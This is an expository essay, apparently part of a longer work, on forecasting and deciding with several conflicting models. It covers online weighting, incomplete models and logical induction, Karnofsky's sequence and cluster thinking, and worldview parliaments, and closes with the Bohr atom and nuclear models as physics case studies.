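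This settles how to revise the weights, but not which assumption to change inside a model that keeps failing. It also depends on activating each model at the right times. Pfitzner and colleagues faced this problem when they combined 11 temperature forecasts at 33 weather stations. Some were deliberately extreme. One gave a temperature with only a 10 per cent chance of anything colder. This forecast is too cold on most days, so ordinary weighting soon reduces its weight almost to zero. When it becomes accurate for a short time, as it did one December in Chamonix, its weight can't recover fast enough to help.

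Pfitzner and colleagues therefore made the extreme forecasts into specialists. Nobody knows in advance when these specialists will be useful, so they trained a separate model to predict when the ordinary combination would be too warm or too cold, and activated the specialists accordingly. They report a lower average error and fewer large errors than with ordinary weighting. Their theoretical guarantee depends on how well the activation model works, so part of the problem of weighting models becomes one of predicting when each model will be useful.

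The best model can also change without warning. Suppose model A is perfect for 500 rounds and then loses 1 unit in each of the next 500, while model B loses 1 unit in each of the first 500 rounds and is perfect afterward. Hedge gives A nearly all the weight by round 500 and keeps it there almost to the end, losing about 500 units. Its regret is close to zero because A and B each lose 500, but a learner that switched from A to B after round 500 would have lost almost nothing.

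Neuteboom describes a remedy that starts new copies of the algorithm at different times and treats each copy as a specialist. A copy that starts just after the change has no record of A's early success, so it quickly favours B. Starting one in every round would mean running 1,000 copies by round 1,000. If the copies run for 1 round, 2 rounds, 4 rounds, 8 rounds and so on, only 10 are running in that round.

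### Incomplete models

When a specialist abstains, it makes no forecast for the whole round, but a model can also forecast only part of what happens in a round. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such a model as the set of all probability distributions that agree with it. For example, a model that gives rain a 20 per cent chance and doesn't forecast wind becomes the set of all joint distributions of rain and wind that give rain a probability of 0.2. Such a set is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two distributions in the set is also in the set.

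The same idea applies to an endless sequence of bits. The incomplete model "every even-numbered bit is 0" contains distributions in which the odd-numbered bits are coin tosses, others in which they follow a pattern, and others in which they depend on the learner's own forecasts. It assigns no probabilities to these distributions. Two incomplete models can often both be right, whereas two complete models that assign different probabilities can't both be exactly right. For example, "every even-numbered bit is 0" is compatible with "there are never three 1s in a row" but not with "every third bit is 1", because the sixth bit would have to be both 0 and 1.

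Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. The proof needs a technical condition on how the models take account of past observations. In the example, if every even-numbered bit is 0, the probability the forecaster assigns to 0 approaches 1, both for the next even-numbered bit and for those a fixed distance ahead. This holds even if the forecaster isn't given any information about which models are true, and even if the odd-numbered bits are too complicated for it ever to predict.

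The proof treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each incomplete model has gamblers who bet whenever the prices conflict with it. Suppose that under one model every even-numbered bit is 0, and that a ticket paying £1 if the next even-numbered bit is 0 costs 80p. A gambler for that model buys the ticket and makes 20p if the model is true. Kosoy shows that the forecaster can always set prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, and that this limits how much any one of them can win. If the model is true and the price stayed at 80p, the gambler's winnings would grow without limit, so the price must rise towards £1. The proof needs each model's set of distributions to be convex so that, when a forecast lies outside the set, some bet is profitable under every distribution inside it.

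Incomplete models can express some things that specialists can't. If each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, a model can predict that the next one will be odd without assigning separate probabilities to 1 and 3. Another of Kosoy's examples specifies only that 0, 1 and 2 each have a probability of at least 0.1. This describes any process seen through a sensor that gives a completely random reading 30 per cent of the time.

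### Logical induction

Kosoy adapted the betting market from logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A statement such as "the trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7" is either true or false, but someone without time to work it out might reasonably give it a probability of 0.1. In logical induction, a statement's probability is the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the statement turns out to be true.

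The traders in this market are computer programs with limited running time. Each can follow a partial strategy, such as trading only in statements about the digits of pi. Another might trade only when the prices of a statement and its denial add up to less than £1. If they cost 40p and 50p, it buys both tickets for 90p and is certain to receive £1. Traders that profit can affect prices more, and those that lose their money stop affecting them, so a trader's wealth works somewhat like a model's weight in Hedge.

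A set of prices over time counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The second trader therefore can't profit from the same gap for ever, so the prices of a statement and its denial must converge to a total of £1. No trader needs a global theory for prices to become consistent in the limit, because some partial strategy can make money from inconsistent prices.

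These results are about limits, which wouldn't change if the first million prices were different. A user therefore can't learn from them how far today's prices are from consistent ones, or how long the correction will take.

Even some of the limit results are weak. A set of forecasts is unbiased if the average difference between outcomes and forecasts goes to zero. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that one theorem about logical inductors shows only that this difference keeps returning close to zero, not that it stays there. A stronger theorem requires suitable feedback about earlier statements.

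### A bound for partial patterns

Kusum's own result concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that mixes all computable models and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. This method can fail to learn a simple pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane found a sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the one before it, yet the ordinary method never comes to assign reliably high probability to the copied bits. They used the method's forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits. An adjusted version does learn patterns of this kind.

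The ordinary method would learn the pattern if its mixture contained a model that copied the previous bit at even positions and used the method's own forecasts at odd ones, which amounts to abstaining there. But those forecasts are not computable, so the mixture can't contain such a model.

Kusum avoids this problem by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program also uses the oracle. It answers at random in borderline cases, which avoids the paradoxes such questions could create. With the oracle, the mixture contains models that use the mixture's own forecasts.

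The theorem covers incomplete models that give a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is 1. Write dₜ for how far the forecast at step t lies outside these limits. If the true distribution always respects the limits, then

expected total of dₜ² ≤ ½ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the limits, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. If K and C added up to 100, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the limits would be at most about 3,500, even in an endless sequence. Kosoy's theorem covers many more kinds of model but gives no such figure.

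This is still far from a practical guarantee because no computer can run the method exactly, the size of C is unknown, and the errors may come at any time.

### What the guarantees leave out

Hedge's guarantee is relative to the best model on the list, so it is weak when every model is poor. If the best of 10 models loses 600 units in 1,000 rounds, the learner can lose up to 634, whereas forecasting 50 per cent every time would lose only 500. Adding a model that always forecasts 50 per cent limits the learner's loss to about 535.

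Some reliance on the models is unavoidable. Ryabko (2019) explains in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* that if the less expected outcome always happens, no forecaster can do better than giving each outcome an equal chance. He also shows that for some infinite sets of models, no mixture comes close to the best model in the set, although another kind of predictor does. He recommends a set large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if this makes accurate prediction harder.

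A reasoner may also be unable to run every model in every round. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 1992) studies a forecaster who can consider only two models at a time and keeps whichever is more probable given all the data. If one of the models is correct and the search keeps returning to every model, the forecasts become correct in the limit. But Laskey notes that "real forecasters cannot wait until infinity". The forecaster must also remember all the past data to judge a newly chosen model. Laskey warns that a forecaster who judges models only on recent data may drop the correct model for one that happens to have done well recently.

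Accurate prediction also doesn't ensure good decisions. Pfitzner and colleagues point out that avoiding large errors may matter more than good average accuracy, and a learner can have low regret while making its worst errors on the days that matter most.

The problem is worse when the learner's actions affect what happens next. Suppose a learner uses Hedge to choose between cooperating and defecting in a repeated game. Each player loses 0.2 if both cooperate and 0.6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 1. The opponent copies the learner's previous move. Whichever move the opponent makes, the learner loses less by defecting, so Hedge shifts its weight towards defecting. The opponent follows, and the learner loses 0.6 in nearly every round. Its regret is low because regret is calculated with the opponent's actual moves held fixed, and the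 learner would have lost even more by cooperating against those moves. If the learner had always cooperated, the opponent would have done so too, and the learner would have lost only 0.2 a round.

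## Choosing an action when the models give different advice

Many reasoners have to act as well as forecast. For example, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg examine the problem of an insurer that has to charge one price for hurricane cover even when its models disagree. A reasoner can average the models' predictions and pick the action with the best expected result, or can find the action that is best under each model and combine those actions. The two methods can lead to different choices even with the same models and weights.

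### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted two ways of making decisions in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the decision, makes a best guess at each quantity in it, and accepts the conclusion. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives, notes which option looks best from each, and weighs those conclusions against one another. A perspective can be a detailed model or a rough rule, such as "plans like this have usually gone badly".

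His example is a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research to make it more likely that people will eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each would save per dollar and then makes deductions:

- A's estimate loses 50 per cent because the costs and evidence may look better than they are, and another 50 per cent for doubts about the organisation.
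- B's estimate loses 95 per cent because it is speculative, 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent because experts seem to prefer A, and 95 per cent because charities like A have a better record.

This leaves a quarter of A's estimate and 1/8,000 of B's. Karnofsky's sequence thinker still chooses B if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which can easily happen when the calculation includes everyone who might ever live in space.

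The cluster thinker considers the same facts. The calculation for A is impressive and probably not far wrong. B comes out ahead even after the deductions, but this counts only slightly in its favour because the estimate is so uncertain. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour A, so the cluster thinker chooses A.

Karnofsky uses the term "sandboxing" for limiting an uncertain perspective's influence on a decision, however large its claim. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty then gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

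### The case for each style

Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because one wrong number can ruin a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson argued for having one's body frozen after death on the basis of ten propositions, each of which he thought 50 to 80 per cent likely. If the propositions are independent and each is 70 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are true is about 2.8 per cent. If the right probability for one of them is actually 1 in 100,000, the 2.8 per cent estimate is 70,000 times too high.

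A sequence thinker can discount a conclusion for possible mistakes, but has to decide how much to discount it using the same judgement that may have caused them. Karnofsky gives the example of a drunk person who has worked out a clever argument for jumping from a height. That person shouldn't trust any adjustment they make to the argument either. A fixed limit on how much weight such an argument can get would protect them whatever the argument was.

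Karnofsky also believes that the world needs more sequence thinking. It sets out assumptions that other people can check, it can produce ideas that conventional wisdom would reject, and it leads to deeper understanding. He was slow to accept that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, because he underestimated how carefully people had researched the argument. In engineering, a single calculation is sometimes so reliable that other perspectives hardly matter, and sequence and cluster thinking give the same answer. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for making the final choice.

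Robert Wiblin, commenting on GiveWell's essay, pointed out a drawback of sandboxing. In his example, a charity that promotes space colonisation already scores five out of five for possible impact but loses overall. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The charity's score can't go any higher, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures come when the stakes are highest.

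Nick Beckstead, another commenter, worried that a speculative risk of a nuclear meltdown might be outweighed by several confident but trivial considerations, such as rudeness and company policy. Karnofsky replied that a perspective's certainty only limits how much influence it can have. A moderately certain argument can count for a lot if the matter is important, while rudeness counts for little however certain it is. This answers Beckstead if the risk of a meltdown is moderately certain, but an extremely uncertain risk would still have little influence.

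### Averaging predictions does not sandbox

Karnofsky also cites successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics, which generally combine several models and stop any one of them from dominating. Averaged forecasts are often more accurate than single ones. But a commenter on titotal's essay about choosing charities, *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), objected that this evidence supports averaging predictions, whereas cluster thinking combines decisions.

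The difference matters because someone who averages predictions and then picks the option with the highest expected value does no sandboxing. Suppose a speculative option is worth nothing under a model with 99 per cent of the weight and 100,000 under a model with 1 per cent, while a safe option is worth 10 under both. The speculative option then has an expected value of 1,000, so this person picks it.

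| | Weight | Safe option | Speculative option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 99% | 10 | 0 |
| Second model | 1% | 10 | 100,000 |
| Weighted average | | 10 | 1,000 |

The second model contributes 1,000 to the average, so the speculative option wins by a factor of 100. If that model's estimate were ten times larger, the speculative option would win by a factor of 1,000. In a weighted vote, the safe option would win by 99 to 1 in both cases.

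A good forecasting record doesn't show which procedure is better. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening and a forecaster gives it no chance, the forecaster's average squared error rises by only 0.0001, yet the mistake decides the choice between the two options. The person who cited the forecasting evidence in the discussion accepted that he had probably misread it.

Whether to sandbox depends on where the 1 per cent came from. If engineers have good evidence that a dam has a 1 per cent chance of failing and killing 100,000 people, the town should repair it, and should not decide by a vote that would go 99 to 1 against repair. But if 1 per cent is just the smallest number someone felt comfortable writing down, the 1,000 in the table means very little.

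In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) describes people who make the second mistake. They don't feel confident enough to give a strange claim a probability below one in a million. If the claim is that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives, they conclude that the donation has an expected value of at least 10⁴⁴ lives, and their uncertainty about the claim leaves them nearly certain that they should donate.

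The "optimiser's curse" is another reason to discount uncertain estimates. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. In titotal's simulation, the charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. The estimate for the top-ranked charity was typically about 50 lives too high. When some of the charities had errors four times as large as the others, one of these speculative charities ranked first 93 per cent of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

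There is a simple correction when the average true effect is zero. If t is the spread of the true effects and s is the spread of the errors, we multiply each estimate by

t² ÷ (t² + s²).

With t at 100, this multiplier is 0.8 for a charity whose errors have a spread of 50 and 0.2 for one whose errors have a spread of 200. A speculative estimate of 500 lives therefore falls to 100 and a solid estimate of 150 falls to 120, so the solid estimate is now higher. The correction still isn't sandboxing, because making a claim ten times as large also makes the corrected estimate ten times as large. It also requires knowing the spreads, which is hard for real charities.

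### A formula for the ideal

Karnofsky sees both styles as approximations to an ideal way of combining models, which he tries to describe mathematically. Each model gives an estimate e of an action's value. Its uncertainty u is the standard deviation of what the estimate might become if someone improved the model. If these possible changes follow bell curves and are independent between models, the combined estimate is

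(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …).

Suppose one person will win $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and an investor will make $100 if a little-known business succeeds, which he thinks has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Both bets have an expected value of $50. But the second estimate is more uncertain, so if the investor has usually lost money on such bets, that record should count more against the business than against the coin.

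Beckstead tried the formula on two models. The first model's estimate of an action's value is 1,000, with an uncertainty of 10, and the second's is 10,000, with an uncertainty of 100. The formula gives the first estimate 99 per cent of the weight, so the combined estimate is 1,089. Beckstead thought this far too low, since a value near 1,000 is almost impossible under the second model. He suggested weighting each estimate by the probability that its model is right, which would give 5,500 if the two were equally probable. Karnofsky defended 1,089, arguing that the first estimate is much less uncertain. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that when two estimates with such low uncertainty disagree this much, we should conclude that one model is badly wrong, and that the true value probably isn't in between.

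The same numbers show when the formula sandboxes a claim:

| Second model's estimate | Its uncertainty | Its weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1,089 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1% | 1,980 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 1,010 |

A larger claim has more influence if its uncertainty stays the same, and less if its uncertainty grows in proportion. Karnofsky's defence of sandboxing therefore depends on extreme claims being extremely uncertain. That much uncertainty is plausible for the value of colonising space, but someone has to judge in each case whether the claim is that uncertain.

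The formula must also change when models share mistakes. If experts prefer Charity A because of its good record, counting both their opinion and the record counts some evidence twice. In a comment on GiveWell's essay, Colin Rust gave a more general formula that accounts for correlated errors. Suppose one model estimates 1,000 and two others estimate 2,000, each with an uncertainty of 100. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate is 1,667. If the errors of the two that agree have a correlation of 0.9, the combined estimate falls to 1,513, because together they count as little more than one model.

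Karnofsky's worked example combines whole probability distributions by a form of logarithmic pooling, which can limit a claim's influence when linear pooling would not. Suppose one model gives an action's benefit a probability density of 2/x³ for x above 1, so its average is 2. Another model treats every benefit from 1 to a million as equally likely, so its average is about 500,000. With 1 per cent of the weight on the second model, linear pooling gives an average of about 5,002 and logarithmic pooling gives 2.03. But with equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives an average of 1,000. Cotton-Barratt warned that a model containing almost no information can greatly raise the combined average in this way.

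Karnofsky thought his account might be badly flawed. His worked example reports medians because some of the averages were absurd. One model had a median of 22,545 and an average of about 156 billion. Since expected value is an average, the medians don't show what someone maximising expected value would do.

### Combining policies

*Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) proposes combining policies, or plans for how to act, instead of probabilities. The proposal is for people who lack the time or knowledge to merge their worldviews into one. Ngo uses "worldview" to mean something like an ideology, a scientific paradigm or a friend's outlook, which produces opinions without help from any other worldview. His proposal doesn't need the degrees of truth that he later defended.

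One of his examples is a student deciding whether to apply to a university. According to one worldview, the student will probably get in and regret it. According to the other, the student will probably be rejected but would be happy there. With numbers added, the example looks like this:

| | Chance of admission | Chance of being glad, if admitted | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worldview | 90% | 10% | 9% |
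| Second worldview | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average of each column | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Averaging the first two columns separately and multiplying the results gives 25 per cent, although the chance of both is 9 per cent under each worldview. If applying is worth the trouble only when that chance is above 15 per cent, someone who relies on the separate averages would apply, even though applying is not worth the trouble under either worldview.

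A careful Bayesian can avoid this mistake without combining policies. With equal weights, the chance of admission is 50 per cent, but admission would be evidence for the first worldview, raising its weight to 90 per cent. The chance of being glad after admission is then 18 per cent, so the chance of being both admitted and glad is half that, or 9 per cent. The example therefore counts against averaging each estimate separately, which Ngo believes is what people usually do.

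A Bayesian has more trouble when worldviews differ about what is valuable. Multiplying all of one worldview's values by 1,000 changes none of its recommendations, but it lets that worldview dominate any sum across worldviews. One remedy is to rescale each worldview's values to have the same spread over the available options. Ngo objects that the result depends on how finely someone divides the options.

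Suppose a traveller can go to Paris, go to Rome or stay at home. One worldview gives Paris a value of 10 and the rest 0, while another gives Rome 10 and the rest 0. When each worldview's values are divided by their standard deviation, Paris and Rome tie. Now suppose the traveller lists eight ways of getting to Paris as separate options. Paris is then 2.5 standard deviations above the alternatives for the first worldview, but Rome is 3.3 above them for the second, so Rome wins even though both worldviews value each destination as before.

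Ngo would judge a worldview by the quality of its advice, which can be bad even when its predictions are accurate. An investor who predicts that every new company will fail might be right 99 times out of 100. But if the one success repays its stake 200 times over, an investor who put the same amount into all 100 companies would double their money.

### A parliament of worldviews

Ngo suggests combining policies by imagining a parliament in which each worldview has votes in proportion to its weight. The idea comes from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009) described the parliament as a metaphor that he and Toby Ord didn't think was literally correct. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer a version with "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 40 per cent of the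 votes has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen.

Under majority rule, delegates for a worldview with 60 per cent of the votes would win every time and have no reason to compromise. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its votes, the minority has something to trade. Suppose worldviews A and B have 60 and 40 per cent of the votes, and the parliament has to make two decisions. By A's standards, winning the first decision is worth 10 and winning the second is worth 2. By B's standards, winning the first is worth 2 and winning the second is worth 10.

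| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on both decisions | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 | 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 |
| A takes the first decision, B the second | 10 | 10 |

The trade is better for both worldviews. Showing this requires comparing each worldview's prospects with and without the trade, but not comparing A's units with B's.

*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) develops the idea using the mathematics of bargaining. John Nash's solution, for example, picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. For the trade in the table, this product is (10 − 7.2) × (10 − 4.8), or 14.56, and no other division of the two decisions gives a higher one. Multiplying all of A's values by 1,000 would multiply every product by 1,000, so the choice would stay the same.

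Avoiding comparisons between worldviews also has a drawback. If there is only one decision with two options, Nash's method can't account for one worldview having far more at stake than the other, and there is nothing to trade. Ngo thinks such cases are rare outside textbooks, because people usually have many options. A budget, for example, is easy to divide, and half the money usually achieves more than half as much by each worldview's standards, because it goes to the most valuable projects first. In a comment on *The best cause will disappoint you*, someone who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving cites the optimiser's curse as one reason to favour "worldview diversification", which divides money in this way.

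### What the parliament requires

We know less about the quality of a worldview's advice than about the accuracy of its predictions. If a worldview gives advice about a dozen careers, a person who enters one of them can't find out how the advice about the others would have worked out. Hedge, an algorithm for weighting forecasters, needs every model's loss in every round, but someone who acts on one piece of advice usually sees only the result of that action.

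Ngo proposes using a worldview's predictions as indirect evidence about how good its advice is. Overconfidence should then count only slightly against a worldview if it doesn't change which options look best. A correct prediction that most people rejected should count for more than a precise one that everyone shared, since it can reveal opportunities that others have missed. This approach is sensible, but the person using it has to judge how strongly good predictions indicate good advice, and may have few cases on which to base that judgment.

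The imagined delegates might also behave strategically. A delegate could threaten to vote for something terrible unless the others gave way, or pretend to care about a decision to win a concession by giving it up. In the example with two decisions, A's delegates might claim the second decision is worth 9 to them and demand a share of it. The person imagining the parliament can forbid threats and lies, and Ngo assumes that bargaining between worldviews is in good faith. But these rules don't come from any of the worldviews, so the person has to choose and defend them separately.

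Bargaining well also requires the delegates to understand one another, because A's delegates can't offer a good trade without knowing which decisions matter most to B. Ngo admits that this is close to comparing worldviews, which his method was meant to avoid. He replies that people find fair compromise intuitive and can manage simple negotiations over a few decisions. That makes the parliament useful for dividing a budget or a week's time, but nobody has a general procedure for finding the best bargain.

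### Looking inside the worldviews

A commenter on *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* objected that the proposal treats worldviews as black boxes. Most worldviews make strong predictions about only a few things, so two of them seldom make strong predictions about the same question. The commenter recommends that when two worldviews do conflict, the reasoner find out why each has worked elsewhere and which is likely to fail here. Until then, the reasoner should record the contradiction and admit not knowing which worldview is wrong.

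Ngo replied that some worldviews clash even on subjects they barely cover. An environmentalist may know little about the economy and still be confident that the details will support environmentalism. He agreed that looking inside worldviews works better when there is time. Their positions ended up close because the commenter accepted that people sometimes have to act before they can resolve a contradiction.

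The university example shows how both approaches can be useful. The student might discover that both worldviews depend on how good the department is. A weak department would be easy to get into but disappointing, while a strong one would be hard to get into but rewarding. Applying is a bad choice under both worldviews, so the student doesn't need to investigate the department's quality to make this decision. But suppose a scholarship made even a 10 per cent chance of admission worth taking for someone who would probably be happy there. Applying would then be a good choice under the second worldview, but it could still be a bad one under the first, because the student would probably get in and regret it. The department's quality would then be worth investigating.

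## Case studies from physics: the Bohr atom and the atomic nucleus

Finding out why each of two conflicting models works can take a long time. Physicists have had more than a century to explain the success of Niels Bohr's famous 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which many philosophers consider self-contradictory. They have had about ninety years to explain why their models of the atomic nucleus work, and they still use models that make incompatible assumptions.

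### Bohr's atom

Bohr pictured hydrogen as a light electron circling a heavy nucleus, like a planet around the Sun. As Ghins (2012) explains in *Bohr's Modelling of the Atom*, this picture conflicted with classical electrodynamics, the nineteenth-century theory of electricity, magnetism and light. In that theory, a charge gives off light whenever it changes speed or direction. An orbiting electron would therefore lose energy and spiral into the nucleus within about 10⁻¹¹ seconds, and the frequency of its light would change continuously as it fell. Real hydrogen atoms don't collapse, and they give off light only when something excites them, and then only at certain frequencies.

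Bohr kept classical mechanics for the orbit and denied the radiation. He made four assumptions:

1. Electrical attraction holds the electron in a circular orbit, so e²/r² = mv²/r, where r is the radius of the orbit and e, m and v are the electron's charge, mass and speed.
2. The only possible orbits are those with mvr = nh/2π, where n is a positive whole number and h is Planck's constant.
3. An electron in one of these orbits gives off no light.
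4. When an electron jumps to an orbit of lower energy, it gives off light whose frequency is the lost energy divided by h.

Assumptions 1 and 2 fix the energy of each orbit at −2π²me⁴/(n²h²), which is −13.6/n² electronvolts. A jump from n = 3 to n = 2 therefore releases 1.89 electronvolts, as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, where hydrogen does have a bright line. Bohr also calculated the constant that sets the frequencies of all hydrogen's lines. He got 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, close to the measured 3.29 × 10¹⁵, although nobody yet had precise values for e, m and h.

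In *Chunk and permeate II*, Brown and Priest (2015) reconstruct this reasoning by dividing it into separate chunks. One chunk contains Bohr's assumptions, including the classical mechanics of the orbit, and we use it to calculate the frequencies. The other contains classical electrodynamics, which physicists still needed to interpret instruments such as the grating, a surface ruled with fine lines that sends each wavelength in a different direction. According to classical wave theory, light of 656 nanometres leaves a grating with 600 lines per millimetre at an angle of about 23 degrees, so an observer can test Bohr's calculation by looking for light at that angle.

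The frequencies pass from Bohr's chunk into the classical one, but the classical law that orbiting charges radiate stays out of Bohr's chunk, so nobody can use it there to derive the collapse of the atom.

A simpler rule would let a statement pass into a chunk whenever it is consistent with what the chunk already contains. Brown and Priest show that this rule would lead to contradictions. Classical electrodynamics entails that the electron's orbit is unstable. It therefore entails "if the orbit is stable, the Moon is hollow", because standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. This statement is consistent with Bohr's assumptions, so it passes into his chunk. That chunk already contains "the orbit is stable", so it follows that the Moon is hollow, and the same steps can be used to prove that the Moon isn't hollow.

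The two chunks nearly agree about the frequency of light from large orbits. In classical electrodynamics, a circling electron emits light at the frequency of its orbit. When an electron jumps from n = 100 to n = 99, Bohr's frequency for the light is only 1.5 per cent higher than the frequency of the orbit it leaves. For a jump from n = 2 to n = 1, Bohr's frequency is three times that of the orbit it leaves. The near agreement for large orbits is some reason to trust classical electrodynamics for a grating, which is far larger than any atom.

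### Was Bohr's model inconsistent?

Some philosophers deny that the model contained a contradiction. Vickers (2008), in *Bohr's Theory of the Atom*, argues that whether the theory was consistent depends on what we count as part of it and what we take to follow from it. He concludes that it became inconsistent only in 1917, when physicists added the quantum adiabatic principle, which concerns slow changes to an atom. Ghins also argues that Bohr's model is consistent. One defense of this view is that Bohr rejected classical electrodynamics for electrons in his special orbits and accepted it elsewhere.

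Brown and Priest agree that Bohr's own beliefs may have been consistent, since he might have trusted classical electrodynamics only on large scales. They still count the sentences he used as inconsistent, because the unrestricted classical theory rules out a stable orbit.

The dispute matters less for how someone should reason. We can put "orbiting charges radiate, except in Bohr's orbits" on a single list with his other assumptions, or keep the unrestricted law in a separate chunk. Either way, we can't apply the law to Bohr's orbits. A single list is better if someone can state the exception precisely, but in 1913 nobody knew how far it extended. Brown and Priest note that John Norton later found such a list for a related case, Planck's law for the light from hot bodies. Norton derived Planck's law from a part of classical electrodynamics that is consistent with the quantum rules.

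### What one success can prove

Bohr's atom is evidence that people can get accurate new predictions from assumptions they can't safely combine. After Bohr applied his model to helium with one of its two electrons removed, the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the predicted frequencies were slightly wrong. Bohr had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy. When he gave it a finite mass, the predicted ratio of these helium frequencies to the corresponding hydrogen ones rose from 4 to about 4.0016, which fitted the measurements better. The corrected calculation also predicted lines that nobody had yet observed.

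Such success doesn't show that the assumptions were true. Vickers, in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, argues that the helium result will be difficult to explain by the truth, or even approximate truth, of the assumptions behind it. He thinks this is almost certainly impossible for Arnold Sommerfeld's prediction of hydrogen's fine structure, the splitting of its spectral lines into several very close together. Sommerfeld got the right answer without knowing that electrons have spin, which is essential to the modern explanation.

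A single case also can't show how often a method works. Bohr's hydrogen atom is much better known than physicists' failed attempts to extend the same ideas to ordinary helium, which has two electrons. To estimate the method's success rate, we would need a list of cases that includes the failures, and a comparison with scientists who insisted on consistency. Brown and Priest also had the benefit of hindsight, since they chose their chunks a century after Bohr's calculation succeeded. The nucleus allows a fairer test in this respect, because physicists can choose weights for its models before comparing the combined predictions with newly measured nuclei.

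### The nucleus as a drop of liquid

A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, known together as nucleons. In the 1930s physicists began to model it as a drop of liquid that is hard to compress and has surface tension. Somà (2018), in *From the liquid drop model to lattice QCD*, gives the resulting formula for a nucleus's binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull it apart completely. For Z protons, N neutrons and A nucleons in total, it is

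E = a_v A − a_s A^(2/3) − a_c Z²/A^(1/3) − a_a (N − Z)²/(4A) − δ/A^(1/2).

Physicists choose the constants to fit measured nuclei. Each term describes a different influence:

| Term | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Volume, a_v | Each nucleon attracts its neighbours, so binding grows with the number of nucleons |
| Surface, a_s | Nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbours |
| Electrical, a_c | Protons repel one another |
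| Asymmetry, a_a | Unequal numbers of protons and neutrons weaken the binding |
| Pairing, δ | Nuclei with even numbers of protons and neutrons are more tightly bound |

The formula explains why splitting a large nucleus releases energy. If uranium-236, with 92 protons, splits into two equal halves, the volume and asymmetry terms don't change. With typical values of 18 MeV (million electronvolts) for a_s and 0.71 MeV for a_c, creating the extra surface takes about 180 MeV, but separating the protons releases about 360 MeV. The split therefore releases about 180 MeV, ignoring a small change in the pairing term. The drop must stretch before it divides, which initially takes energy, so uranium nuclei don't all split at once.

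### The nucleus as independent particles

The drop formula describes the overall trend in binding energies, but some nuclei are more tightly bound than it predicts. Somà notes that the differences peak at 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126 neutrons. Physicists call these the magic numbers, and protons show a similar pattern. Lead-208, the heaviest known stable nucleus, has a magic number of both protons (82) and neutrons (126).

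The shell model explains this by treating each nucleon as moving independently in the average force from all the others. The nucleons occupy fixed energy levels grouped into shells, and a nucleus with full shells is especially stable. The simplest version gives full shells at 2, 8, 20, 40 and 70, which is wrong after 20. In 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen added a force that depends on how a nucleon's spin lines up with its orbit, and this produced the observed numbers.

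The liquid-drop and shell models make contradictory assumptions about how nucleons move. In a liquid, particles constantly collide with their neighbours, whereas in the shell model each nucleon crosses the nucleus almost undisturbed. The drop can also stretch and wobble, but the original shell model confined the nucleons to a fixed sphere. Frauendorf (2017), in *Beyond the Unified Model*, calls them "two apparently incompatible models" that coexisted until 1952.

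Aage Bohr (Niels Bohr's son) and Ben Mottelson then combined the liquid-drop and shell models in the Unified Model. The shape of the drop determines the average force on each nucleon, and the response of the nucleons determines how the shape moves. These two relations are, in effect, bridge rules between the models. The Unified Model accounted for nuclei that show both kinds of behaviour, such as those that rotate as a whole and also have single nucleons that jump between energy levels.

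The combination has limited scope because it assumes that the nucleus changes shape much more slowly than its nucleons move. Frauendorf compares this to a molecule, in which electrons move about a thousand times as fast as the heavy nuclei. In a nucleus, the energies of single-nucleon excitations are at most about ten times those of rotation and three times those of vibration, so the assumption soon fails as the nucleus gains energy.

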